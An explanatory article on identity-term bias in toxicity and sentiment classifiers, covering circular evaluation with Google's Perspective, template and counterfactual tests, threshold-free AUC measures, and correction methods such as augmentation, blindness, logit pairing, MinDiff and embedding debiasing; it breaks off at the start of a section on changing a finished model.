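When the same classifier filters a model's training data and grades its output, the filter's errors can make the model look safer than it is. Suppose two language models each write 1,000 texts, of which 10 are toxic. The first model, trained on a filtered corpus, mentions gay people harmlessly in 10 texts. The second, trained on an unfiltered corpus, does so in 50. The classifier catches all the toxic texts but also flags 30% of the harmless ones that mention gay people, so it flags 13 texts from the first model and 25 from the second. The first model appears about twice as safe, although the two are equally toxic.

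Researchers labeled training data with Perspective's scores, trained new models on those labels, and then used Perspective to grade the new models. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and say it occurs in some of the field's most influential resources. A model that copied Perspective's mistakes would score well because the test contained the same mistakes. Many of these studies also turned the scores into yes-or-no answers with a threshold, such as 0.7, that they did not justify and sometimes did not report.

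The logic is sound, but Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much bias the loop adds. They say their argument rests on the papers they reviewed and on qualitative evidence. They also note that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than its competitors did about their tools, so the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse. Perspective removed very few mentions at a threshold of 0.8, which suggests that the effect of filtering with it would depend heavily on the threshold. The effect would also depend on how a developer split up the text, because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any text it received.

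Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time without giving researchers version numbers to cite. According to Hartmann and colleagues, when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. In a separate benchmark, rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models. A newer model could therefore look safer than an older one only because Perspective had changed between the two tests.

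In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective on 31 December 2026 because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind and because it wants to work on other problems. It is not offering users direct help with moving to another service.

After that date, nobody outside Google will be able to score a new sentence with Perspective, even to investigate a corpus that a developer filtered with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can use this archive to study the final versions of Perspective, but not to find out how earlier versions would have scored the same texts.

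Switching classifiers may not break the loop. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. The classifier that filtered the Dolma corpus was also trained on Jigsaw's data. If a developer filters a corpus with one of these and evaluates the resulting model with the other, the two classifiers may well make the same mistakes.

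## How the error is detected, and why ordinary tests miss it

Developers normally check a classifier on a held-out test set, a batch of labelled texts not used in training. This is a good way to detect memorisation, because a model that has only memorised its training texts will do badly on new ones. It is less useful for detecting shortcuts, because the test set is usually a random part of the data the developers collected, so a false pattern in the training set will also be in the test set.

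According to Google, Perspective performed well on the test data, but neither this test nor Jigsaw's check of the labels revealed the false positives that users later found.

A shortcut can improve a model's test score. At the rates in the Wikipedia data, a test set of 10,000 comments would include about 50 with the word "gay", 29 of them toxic. Suppose nothing else in these 50 comments indicates whether they are toxic. A model that flags all 50 as toxic gets 29 right, while a model that treats the word as neutral and flags none gets 21 right. A developer who chose by test score would pick the biased model.

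*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) compares several versions of a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, most of them with methods meant to stop identity terms from affecting the score. In the standard version, replacing one identity term with another changed the score of a short harmless comment by an average of 0.14. In the others, the average change ranged from 0.127 down to zero. Yet on the ordinary test set, every version had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964.

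Test data from other sources is a better check, although the results are harder to interpret. Jigsaw reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own held-out data. Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit of moderation services measured 0.97 for Perspective on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, but only 0.83, 0.74 and 0.70 on three datasets from other researchers. Some of the drop must come from the datasets themselves, since two of the three focus on hate speech without obvious insults. Amazon's service also fell from 0.97 on Civil Comments to 0.75 on the dataset where Perspective did worst, while OpenAI's scored 0.87 on both.

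### Changing one word and comparing the scores

A more direct approach is to write test sentences for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Dixon and colleagues used a template test of this kind, in which a model that relies on an identity term will make mistakes that are easy to count. A program can produce thousands of sentences from a few templates, so the tester doesn't have to search for rare comments.

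Garg and colleagues turned the idea into a measure called counterfactual token fairness. A counterfactual is a copy of a text with one identity term replaced by another, and the measure is the average change in the score:

gap(x) = average over x' of |f(x) - f(x')|

Here f is the model's score, x is the original text and x' is one of its counterfactuals. A model satisfies counterfactual token fairness if no replacement changes the score by more than a small amount that the tester chooses in advance.

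Their standard model gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" changed the score to 0.46 for "Muslim", 0.28 for "Jewish", 0.04 for "Christian" and 0.02 for "straight". These scores differ from the original by 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, so the sentence's gap, which is the average difference, is 0.78. The same calculation gives "Some people are straight" a gap of 0.42, even though its score of 0.02 is reasonable. The gap shows that the scores are inconsistent, but not which of them are wrong.

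A model with no gap can still be useless. One that scored every text 0.5 would satisfy counterfactual token fairness completely, so a tester also has to measure accuracy.

Sentences that differ only in an identity term should sometimes get different scores. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which is arguably more toxic than "That's so straight" because people often use "gay" as an insult. The researchers call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and warn that requiring equal scores for them could harm the more vulnerable group. They therefore concentrated on harmless comments of at most ten words, where replacing the identity term is more likely to make sense and less likely to create an insult.

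They expect sentiment analysis to be harder in this respect, because asymmetric pairs will not divide as neatly by label. For example, "The hotel cancelled our booking because we are gay" describes discrimination. Replacing "gay" with "straight" makes the event so unusual that a reader might take the sentence as a joke.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The largest comparison of sentiment systems, which Jurafsky and Martin recount in their textbook, is Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). It used the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates. Seven templates contain an emotional word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market". The person is either a noun phrase, such as "my mom" or "my dad", or one of 40 first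 names, half of them common among African Americans and half among European Americans.

The 219 systems were entries by 50 teams in a competition to estimate emotion in tweets. Each entry scored the strength of anger, fear, joy, sadness or positive sentiment from 0 to 1. The organisers gave the teams a second test set of unknown origin along with the usual one, and revealed only after the competition that it tested for bias, so the teams could not adjust their systems for it.

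Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race in each entry. They used a strict statistical test because with 438 comparisons, a few would look significant by chance. The table shows how many entries gave one group significantly higher scores.

| Task | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gender difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant race difference |
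|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Positive sentiment | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the entries had a significant gender difference. The race results were more one-sided. Most entries rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful, sadder, less joyful and less positive.

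The average differences were small, at most 0.03 in the entries with a significant gender bias, but changing one word shifted the score by as much as 0.34 for a single pair. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether a consistent difference of under 3% of the scale matters in practice, which would depend on how the scores are used.

The entries with no significant gender difference were not necessarily better. In the anger task, replacing a woman with a man in a sentence changed their scores by about 0.04 on average, roughly twice as much as in the entries with a significant difference. But their scores moved up about as often as down, so the changes cancelled out and the significance test, which detects consistent bias, missed them. Most of these entries also did badly on the ordinary test.

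Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple baseline that counted single words and learned only from the competition's labelled tweets. Most of the other systems added outside resources, such as sentiment lexicons or models trained on other text. The baseline's race differences spanned less than 0.002, compared with up to 0.15 in the entries for positive sentiment. Their direction was also the opposite of that in the entries, as the baseline scored sentences with African American names slightly higher for positive sentiment and sentences with European American names slightly higher for all four emotions.

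This suggests that much of the race bias came from outside resources, which fits the evidence from word embeddings. The name "Lakisha" may hardly ever appear in a modest set of training tweets, so a system is unlikely to give it a weight unless word embeddings supply one.

It doesn't prove the point, because the entries also used different learning methods, and those can strengthen, hide or reverse a bias in the data. The explanation also works less well for gender. The baseline's gender differences covered a range of 0.09 to 0.2, depending on the task, so a system could learn from the labelled tweets alone that words like "mother" and "father" carry different emotions.

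### Which harmless comments outscore toxic ones

Replacing words shows whether a score changes, but not whether the change leads to a wrong decision. The equality difference that Dixon and colleagues used counts wrong decisions, but it can change a lot with the threshold. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed measures that need no threshold. They separate the test comments that mention a group from the rest, which they call the background, and calculate the AUC for three combinations of toxic and harmless comments.

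| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The model confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC | Background | About the group | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC | About the group | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", with "positive" meaning toxic, and BNSP is the reverse. Suppose three harmless comments about gay people score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and three toxic background comments score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The toxic comment scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67. If three toxic comments about gay people score 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, the subgroup AUC is 1, because each scores higher than all the harmless ones. The model can separate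 toxic from harmless comments about gay people, but a website that uses one threshold for all comments will either delete some of the harmless ones or miss abuse elsewhere.

These measures replaced pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues had introduced. To calculate it for a group, a tester mixes the comments about the group with an equal number drawn from the whole test set, then computes a single AUC for the mixture. In another report from 2019, Borkan and colleagues explain that pinned AUC can hide bias unless the tester controls how many comments in each part are toxic.

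The reason is that the mixture contains four kinds of pair, so pinned AUC is a weighted average of the three measures in the table and the AUC of the background comments. On the template test, where half of the sentences are toxic, each kind of pair counts for a quarter of the average. For "gay", the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.0 and a BPSN AUC of only 0.57, which is little better than guessing. With a background AUC of about 0.95, the average is 0.88, close to the pinned AUC of 0.87 that the team published. The published figure therefore looked moderately good despite the low BPSN AUC.

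The average also changes with the test set. If a tester deletes half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", the pairs that the model gets wrong most often make up 17% of the total instead of 25%. The pinned AUC then rises to about 0.91, even though the model hasn't changed.

The next table gives results for the first and sixth versions of Perspective on the template test. The last two columns come from another of the team's measures, the average equality gap. They show how often a harmless sentence with the term scored higher than a harmless one without it. This figure would be 50% if the term made no difference.

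| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Outscores other harmless sentences, first version | Outscores other harmless sentences, sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.0 | 76% | 82% |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 24% | 33% |

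In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about someone else. This rarely happened in the sixth version, but harmless sentences with "gay" still scored above other harmless sentences 97% of the time. A website that deletes only comments with very high scores would make far fewer errors with the sixth version, but one that shows the lowest-scoring comments first would still push nearly every harmless comment about gay people down the page.

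### What real comments revealed

Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments. They assembled 1.8 million comments from online forums and had people label them for toxicity. For 450,000 of the comments, people also recorded the identities each one referred to. They caught references that a search for identity terms would miss, such as "same-sex marriage" or a phrase about people who do not believe in any god.

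About 8% of all the comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay men or lesbians and 23% of those that mentioned heterosexual people. In the Wikipedia data, only about 6% of the comments with "heterosexual" were toxic. The two datasets may differ because both contain few such comments, or because people who attack heterosexuals seldom use that word.

Perspective also did badly on real comments about the groups for which it did worst on the templates. However, the real comments revealed more bias overall and larger differences between groups. The clearest example is "black", which had an almost perfect BPSN AUC on the templates, but on real comments Black people were among the groups for which Perspective was most biased towards toxicity, along with gay and Jewish people. A tester with only the templates would probably have concluded that Perspective had no serious racial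 bias.

In comments of fewer than 100 characters, where the bias was worst, the first version's scores for toxic and harmless comments about gay people overlapped almost completely. The sixth version separated them better, but the change was much smaller across comments of all lengths. It also did not improve on short comments about Black or Asian people, about whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples to the training data. The templates would not have shown this, because they are simple sentences and the model already did well on those containing "black".

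Some of the difference between templates and real comments may not come from bias. Everyone would agree on how to label a sentence like "I hate all [group]", but people often disagree about comments on race or sexuality. A model will therefore get a lower AUC on such comments even if it ignores the identity. The team acknowledges that real data is noisier.

Another method uses real comments but still changes only one word. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four collections, including Reddit and Facebook, and replaced a pronoun such as "she" with the names of controversial public figures. The comments need no labels, because the test is only whether the score stays the same.

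For the average comment, the gap between the highest and lowest sentiment scores was 0.36 to 0.42 on a scale from -1 to +1, about as large as the gap Engadget found in 2017 between "I'm straight" and "I'm homosexual". The toxicity scores varied by 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, Prabhakaran and colleagues estimate that changing the name could alter the decision for roughly 10% to 40% of the comments the model labelled toxic, depending on the threshold.

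These figures are close to the worst case, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of names, and the researchers deliberately chose controversial people. A name can also carry real meaning; the researchers point out that comparing someone to Hitler is not the same as comparing them to Gandhi.

### Short sentences and hand-picked terms

Templates are easy to control because they leave out most of what people write. According to *BTC-SAM*, which uses language models to generate longer test sentences, the sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus average seven words, and the whole corpus contains only 135 different words. The sentences generated by *BTC-SAM* average 22 words.

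Small changes of wording can also affect the result. One generated sentence, about a man or a woman immersed in coding and solving complex problems, revealed no gender bias, but a reworded version with the same meaning did. Across the 14 public sentiment models in the study, the original sentences revealed an average of about 118 cases of bias per model, and rewording exposed about 58 more. Some of these extra cases may be due to chance, since trying more versions of a sentence makes it more likely that one will cross the limit. Even so, passing with one wording doesn't show that a model would pass with every other wording of the same meaning.

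The tester also has to think of the right terms. Adding a term to a template is easy, but testers won't add one they have never heard of. In tests by Ungless and colleagues, "gay" and "queer" did not affect the scores from Google's analyser but "demisexual" did, so a shorter list of terms would have made the analyser look neutral.

Replacing one group with another in a template cannot test every case, because some templates don't work for every group. The 2026 test set in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* has 553 templates that name a group, and 421 of them work for all seven of its groups. Most of the other 132 involve reclaimed slurs or words that are slurs in only one of their senses, which have no equivalent for the other groups. Classifiers make some of their most damaging mistakes in these cases.

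Generating sentences with a language model reduces some of these problems and adds others. The models in *BTC-SAM* sometimes used "straight" as an adverb, as in going straight to the basketball court. They gave Christian, Jewish and Muslim athletes a different sport each, so the sentences differed in more than religion. They also wrote about a coach who admired a "straight" or "lesbian" volleyball player, although few people would mention a player's sexuality in such a sentence. The researchers discarded 2,248 test cases, some automatically and some by hand.

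### Audits of current services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five moderation services (OpenAI's, Amazon's, Microsoft's, Google's and Perspective). For one test, they took sentence templates from Dixon and colleagues and real posts from a hate speech dataset, then replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority. Unlike Garg and colleagues, they kept the sign of the difference between the two scores, so a negative result means that the minority term received the higher hate speech score.

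"Gay" had an average of -0.24, meaning it raised a sentence's score by almost a quarter of the scale. The average for "LGBTQ+" was only -0.05, so a tester who used only the more formal term would have missed most of the problem. In both sets of sentences, all five services were biased against LGBTQ people, more strongly than against any other group. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

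The researchers also used a method called SHAP to look for the words responsible for the mistakes. SHAP hides different combinations of words in a text and estimates how much each word contributed to the score. On at least one of two datasets, "gay" was among the five words that contributed most to false positives at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perspective. At Amazon, "homosexuality" was among the top five. Users had first complained about Perspective making the same kind of error with the same words seven years earlier.

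The services also missed a lot of abuse that contained no obvious identity terms or insults. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of such statements, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. A reliance on identity terms would explain why the services flag harmless sentences that contain words like "gay" and miss hateful sentences that don't.

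The replacement test can miss bias. Google's service had very high false positive rates for statements about some religious groups, but the test found little bias against Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have been responsible. The service may instead have raised the score for every religion, since "Christians", "Mormon" and "Hindu" were among the words that contributed most to its false positives. If "Muslim" and "Christian" both raise a score by 0.5, replacing one with the other leaves the score the same, so the test finds no bias even when the service flags statements about both groups.

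At the group level, Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC six years after its inventors had criticised it. They gave each group equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, which deals with the problem of changing proportions, but a bad result for one kind of pair can still be hidden in the average.

### Language models as scorers

Companies increasingly use language models for this work, and tests of them give mixed results. *BTC-SAM* tested 14 sentiment models that were among the most downloaded on a public website for sharing models. A model failed if changing the group mentioned in a sentence changed the label or moved the score by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure rate was 17.2% for sentences that differed only in whether someone was straight, gay, lesbian or bisexual, compared with 5.8% for those that differed only in gender.

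The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a test with four versions of a sentence has more chances to fail than a test with two. The number of versions can't explain the whole difference, though, since the race test had five and failed in only 11.2% of cases. The failure rate also doesn't show which group got the lower score.

MiniMax's results in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* suggest that newer and more capable models can be much more consistent. But those results pool gay people with six other groups, and they come only from hateful sentences, where a changed answer means the model missed hatred against at least one group. They do not measure how often a model would flag a harmless sentence about gay people, the mistake that made Perspective notorious.

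A model can also treat groups consistently and still flag too many comments. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku labelled 1.25 million news comments and called 22.3% of them toxic, about three times the share that human raters did. It wrongly flagged 18.8% of the comments that people considered harmless. These figures are not broken down by identity, so they are not evidence of bias between groups, but they show why a tester should report each group's false positive rate as well as the differences between groups.

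A few results suggest that some models have now gone too far the other way. In the tests by Ungless and colleagues, Google's analyser gave slightly higher scores to sentences about queer people. In the 2025 audit, most of the moderation services gave lower hate speech scores to terms for Latino people than to "white". Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, found that models writing profiles of imaginary people made a far larger share of them LGBTQ than in the real population, although that concerns how often a group appears, not how positively a model rates it.

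The closest test for sexual orientation uses pairs of sentences such as "No one likes gay people because..." and the same sentence about straight people. As *PRIDE* (2025) explains, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the rest of the sentence after each term, then converts the difference into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means the model assigns both versions the same probability. Above 50, it assigns a higher probability to the hostile sentence about queer people, and below 50, to the one about straight people.

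*WinoQueer-NL* (2026) applied this test to Dutch language models. The scores for gay and queer people were often below 50, while those for transgender and non-binary people were consistently high. One average for all LGBTQ people would have hidden both results. The researchers warn that a low score does not show that a model is fair, because it may reflect reverse bias or only how common the words are.

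Other evidence still points to the original problem. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, gave language models survey questions about how society sees various groups, and the answers contained more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities. People's answers did too, so the models' answers may simply have described society's views accurately. But the models also used stereotypes when they wrote stories, a task that didn't involve describing society's views.

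The sentence pairs and survey questions do not directly measure sentiment analysis. A model may assign a low probability to a hostile sentence about gay people and still give "I'm gay" a negative score, or the reverse. To find out whether an analyser scores such sentences too low or too high, a developer has to compare its scores for the same sentences with "gay" and "straight", keep the sign of the difference, and repeat the test with other wordings and on real reviews.

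## Methods of correction and what they achieve

A developer who finds that the word "gay" lowers a sentiment analyser's scores can change the training data, the text the model receives, the training method, the vectors that represent words, or the finished model. Several of these changes can give "gay" and "straight" the same score without making that score correct, and some make the model worse at recognising attacks on gay people.

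### Adding, copying and relabelling examples

If harmless examples are scarce, a developer can collect more, as Dixon and colleagues did with their Wikipedia passages. Counterfactual augmentation generates them from existing training texts. A program copies every text that contains an identity term, replaces the term with another and keeps the label. For example, "My gay brother loved this hotel" is copied as "My straight brother loved this hotel", and both are labeled positive.

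Adding a copy of each comment with the identity word swapped gives both words the same mix of labels, but that mix may still differ from the mix across all comments. Suppose 60 of 100 comments with "gay" are toxic, and 10 of 100 with "straight". After copying and swapping, each word appears in 200 comments, of which 70 (35%) are toxic. If only 10% of all comments are toxic, "gay" is still a sign of toxicity, and "straight" has become one.

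Swapping can also change what a language model learns in pretraining. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a corpus small enough to train a model in about 30 GPU-hours. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. The model became clearly less biased but lost some language ability. A control model, trained with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences, lost just as much ability but became only slightly less biased. Most of the reduction in bias therefore came from the swaps, and the lost ability probably came from the repetition.

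A method with a similar name can make the problem worse. To produce "counterfactually augmented data", people make the smallest edit to a text that *changes* its label. If someone makes a sexist tweet harmless by replacing only the word "women", a model trained on both versions may learn that "women" is what makes a tweet sexist. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) found that such data improved a BERT model's overall performance on posts from new sources. But on harmless posts with gendered words, the model's false positive rate for sexism rose from 16% to 37%. For hate speech, the rate rose from 36% to 43% on real posts but fell from 24% to 8% on the HateCheck test cases.

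Copying texts does not help when their labels are wrong, because the copies have the same labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tested several automatic methods on toxicity classifiers and found that the methods had difficulty reducing bias against particular words and dialects. It worked better to correct labels that dialect might have influenced, although the corrections were synthetic and did not come from new annotation.

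Developers can correct a dataset more easily if they know how it was made. Some publish a datasheet, which answers standard questions about where the texts came from, who labelled them and what the data is for. Developers need such records to calculate importance weights for texts or to give a minority's ratings extra weight. Documentation changes a model's scores only if somebody acts on it. None of these experiments measured whether better-documented datasets lead to fairer models, so they support documentation only indirectly, through the corrections it makes possible.

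### Hiding the identity terms

A developer can also replace every identity term on a list with the same placeholder before the text reaches the model. Garg and colleagues call this blindness. "I'm gay" and "I'm straight" become the same input, so they must get the same score.

The placeholder also hides information that the model may need. "Women belong in the kitchen" is a sexist stereotype and "Men belong in the kitchen" is not, but a blind model receives the same input for both. Blindness does not remove every clue to the group either. Garg and colleagues point out that "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ after the replacement, because the words "church" and "temple" remain.

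Masking words tied to identities can make a classifier much less accurate. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) masked the words most closely tied to each identity in news comments. The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both how much toxicity it catches and how many of its flags are correct, fell from 0.64 to 0.55. Part of that loss may come from the automatically generated word list, which had 751 entries and included "world" and "europe".

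Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, masked only the words that name social groups. On a scale of 0 to 100, F1 fell from 73.3 to 71.2 on posts from the social network Gab, and from 78.5 to 70.9 on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. On Stormfront, the group a post mentions is presumably often good evidence that the post is hateful.

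In *SS-BERT* (2021), Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner object that methods like this discard useful evidence. They gave a model two additional inputs: whether a comment contains an identity term, and how subjective its language is. A standard model had wrongly flagged "men and women are segregated in mosques", which states a fact and scores zero for subjectivity. The new model improved F1 on all four of their datasets, but by at most 2.43%. The model might still misclassify a hateful claim worded as a fact.

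### Logit pairing

Training normally reduces only the model's errors on the labels. Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty for giving different scores to texts that differ only in an identity term. The program minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ × Σ average over x' of |g(x) - g(x')|

Here J is the ordinary training error for a text x with the label y, f(x) is the model's score, and g(x) is that score as log-odds, also called a logit. Each x' is a copy of x with a different identity term, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A score of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" has log-odds of 3.9, and a score of 0.02 for "Some people are straight" has log-odds of -3.9. With λ = 1, the pair adds 7.8 to the total. The penalty is zero whenever both sentences get the same score, but J is still smaller when harmless sentences get low scores.

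Garg and colleagues compared the three methods on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They trained each model ten times and used 35 identity terms for the corrections. The table shows the average change in toxicity score from replacing one of these terms, along with the scores for two sentences.

| Method | Average change, short harmless comments | Average change, harmless templates | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
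|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Augmentation helped little on real comments and made the model less consistent on the templates. Blindness was perfectly consistent, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag both sentences, while the uncorrected model would flag only one. The placeholder alone scored 0.54, presumably because it had acquired the toxic associations of all the terms it replaced. With logit pairing, a single identity term scored 0.12 on average, so both sentences got low scores.

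The penalty also made the model miss more abuse. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the model with λ = 5 missed 83 that the uncorrected model had identified, and identified only 20 that the uncorrected model had missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, changing the group mentioned could change whether the comment was toxic.

### When a swap should change the score

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give the example of an obscene post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. It remains the same kind of hate speech if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but hardly makes sense if the replacement is "women". Many stereotypes and slurs are hostile to only one group, so a model trained to ignore which group a text names will have trouble recognising them.

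Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where such cases should be rarer. This did not work because the model learned nearly the same vector for every identity term, so it treated the terms alike in toxic comments too. Replacing a term in a toxic comment changed the uncorrected model's score by 0.241 on average, but changed the score by only 0.029 with the restricted penalty.

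Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead filtered the swaps with GPT-2, an early language model. They kept a swap only if GPT-2 assigned the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. If a sentence links Muslims to terrorism, for example, GPT-2 will probably assign a lower score to the version with "Buddhists", so the penalty does not apply to that pair.

With the filter, logit pairing kept F1 at 73.3 on the Gab posts and raised it from 78.5 to 82.0 on the Stormfront posts. Applying the penalty to all swaps in harmless posts lowered F1 to 70.0 on Gab and 77.6 on Stormfront. The filter also more than halved the differences between scores for simple sentences where the group should not affect the score.

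The evidence that the filter identifies the right swaps is weaker. The researchers, acting as annotators, looked at sentences to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability with their original group. When the group was hidden, they picked the original from four options 75% of the time, which suggests that many of these sentences did contain stereotypes. But when they chose the better of two swaps, their choice matched the filter's only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The filter also depends on GPT-2 having learned the stereotype.

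Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that sentiment analysis is easier because identity terms play no special role in it. The earlier example of a hotel that cancels a booking because the guests are gay is an exception.

### MinDiff

MinDiff, a method that Google developed for its own products, does not require any swaps. It compares the scores of harmless texts from two groups, such as comments that mention gay people and comments that do not, and penalises differences between them. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, introduced the original version, which minimises

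L(f(X), Y) + λ × |Corr(f(X), A | Y = 0)|

L is the ordinary training error, A is the group a text belongs to, and Y = 0 restricts the correlation to harmless texts. If harmless texts from one group tend to score higher, the correlation is above zero and the penalty grows.

A correlation of zero means only that the average scores match. Suppose every harmless comment about one group scores 0.3, while half of those about another score 0 and half score 0.6. Both averages are 0.3, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none of the first group's comments and half of the other's. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, therefore replaced the correlation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the whole distribution of scores:

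MMD = mean k(a, a') - 2 × mean k(a, b) + mean k(b, b')

Here a and a' are scores from one group, b and b' are scores from the other, and k measures how close two scores are. One version uses k(a, b) = exp(-(a - b)²/0.1²), which is 1 for equal scores and nearly 0 for scores 0.3 apart. In the example, the three averages are about 1, 0 and 0.5, so the MMD is 1.5. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

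Prost and colleagues compared the two versions on census data, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Without correction, the model was 84.5% accurate and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. The correlation penalty could reduce the difference to 2 points, but accuracy then fell to about 65%. MMD reduced the difference to under 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%.

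They also tested both penalties in a Google classifier whose purpose they do not disclose. Neither penalty noticeably affected the main task. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. This is a large improvement, but the protected group's harmless items were still wrongly flagged almost three times as often as the majority's.

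Equal false positive rates may not always be the right target. In the product that Beutel and colleagues studied, human raters judged more of one group's harmless items to be borderline, which explained part of the difference in false positives.

MinDiff requires group labels for only a small part of the training data, and none once the model is in use. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, give this as the reason Google preferred it to setting a separate threshold for each group. They report that Google had used the method to improve several content moderation classifiers, but they do not name the classifiers or mention the sentiment analyser.

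### Removing a direction from word vectors

Another approach changes the word embeddings before the classifier uses them. A program estimates a direction that represents gender from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removes that component from other words. If b is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, the new vector for a word w is

w' = (w - (w · b) × b) / |w - (w · b) × b|

The dot product w · b measures how far w points in the gender direction, and the division restores the vector to length 1. For example, if a vector has two numbers and the first represents gender, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 1).

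The standard version leaves the gender component in words such as "he" and "mother", because gender is part of their meaning. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found that this version can make a classifier more biased. They trained models to identify people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies, using four versions of the input. The bias column shows the gap between women and men in how often the model identified their occupation correctly, averaged over 28 occupations. The last column shows how accurately a separate classifier could predict a person's gender from the trained model's internal vectors.

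| Input | Accuracy | Bias | Accuracy of guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe vectors | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

About 95% of the words in a biography are not specific to either gender, but their vectors contain small gender components that act as noise. Prost and colleagues argue that standard debiasing removes this noise, so "he" and "she" stand out more clearly. The classifier can then more easily learn which occupations go with which gender.

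Strong debiasing removes the gender component from every word, so that "he" and "she" have the same vector. In one experiment, it reduced bias about as much as deleting the gendered words, with almost no loss of accuracy. The experiment did not involve sentiment, but it shows why a developer who uses debiased vectors, such as Speer's, should still measure the bias of the finished analyser.

### Changing a finished model

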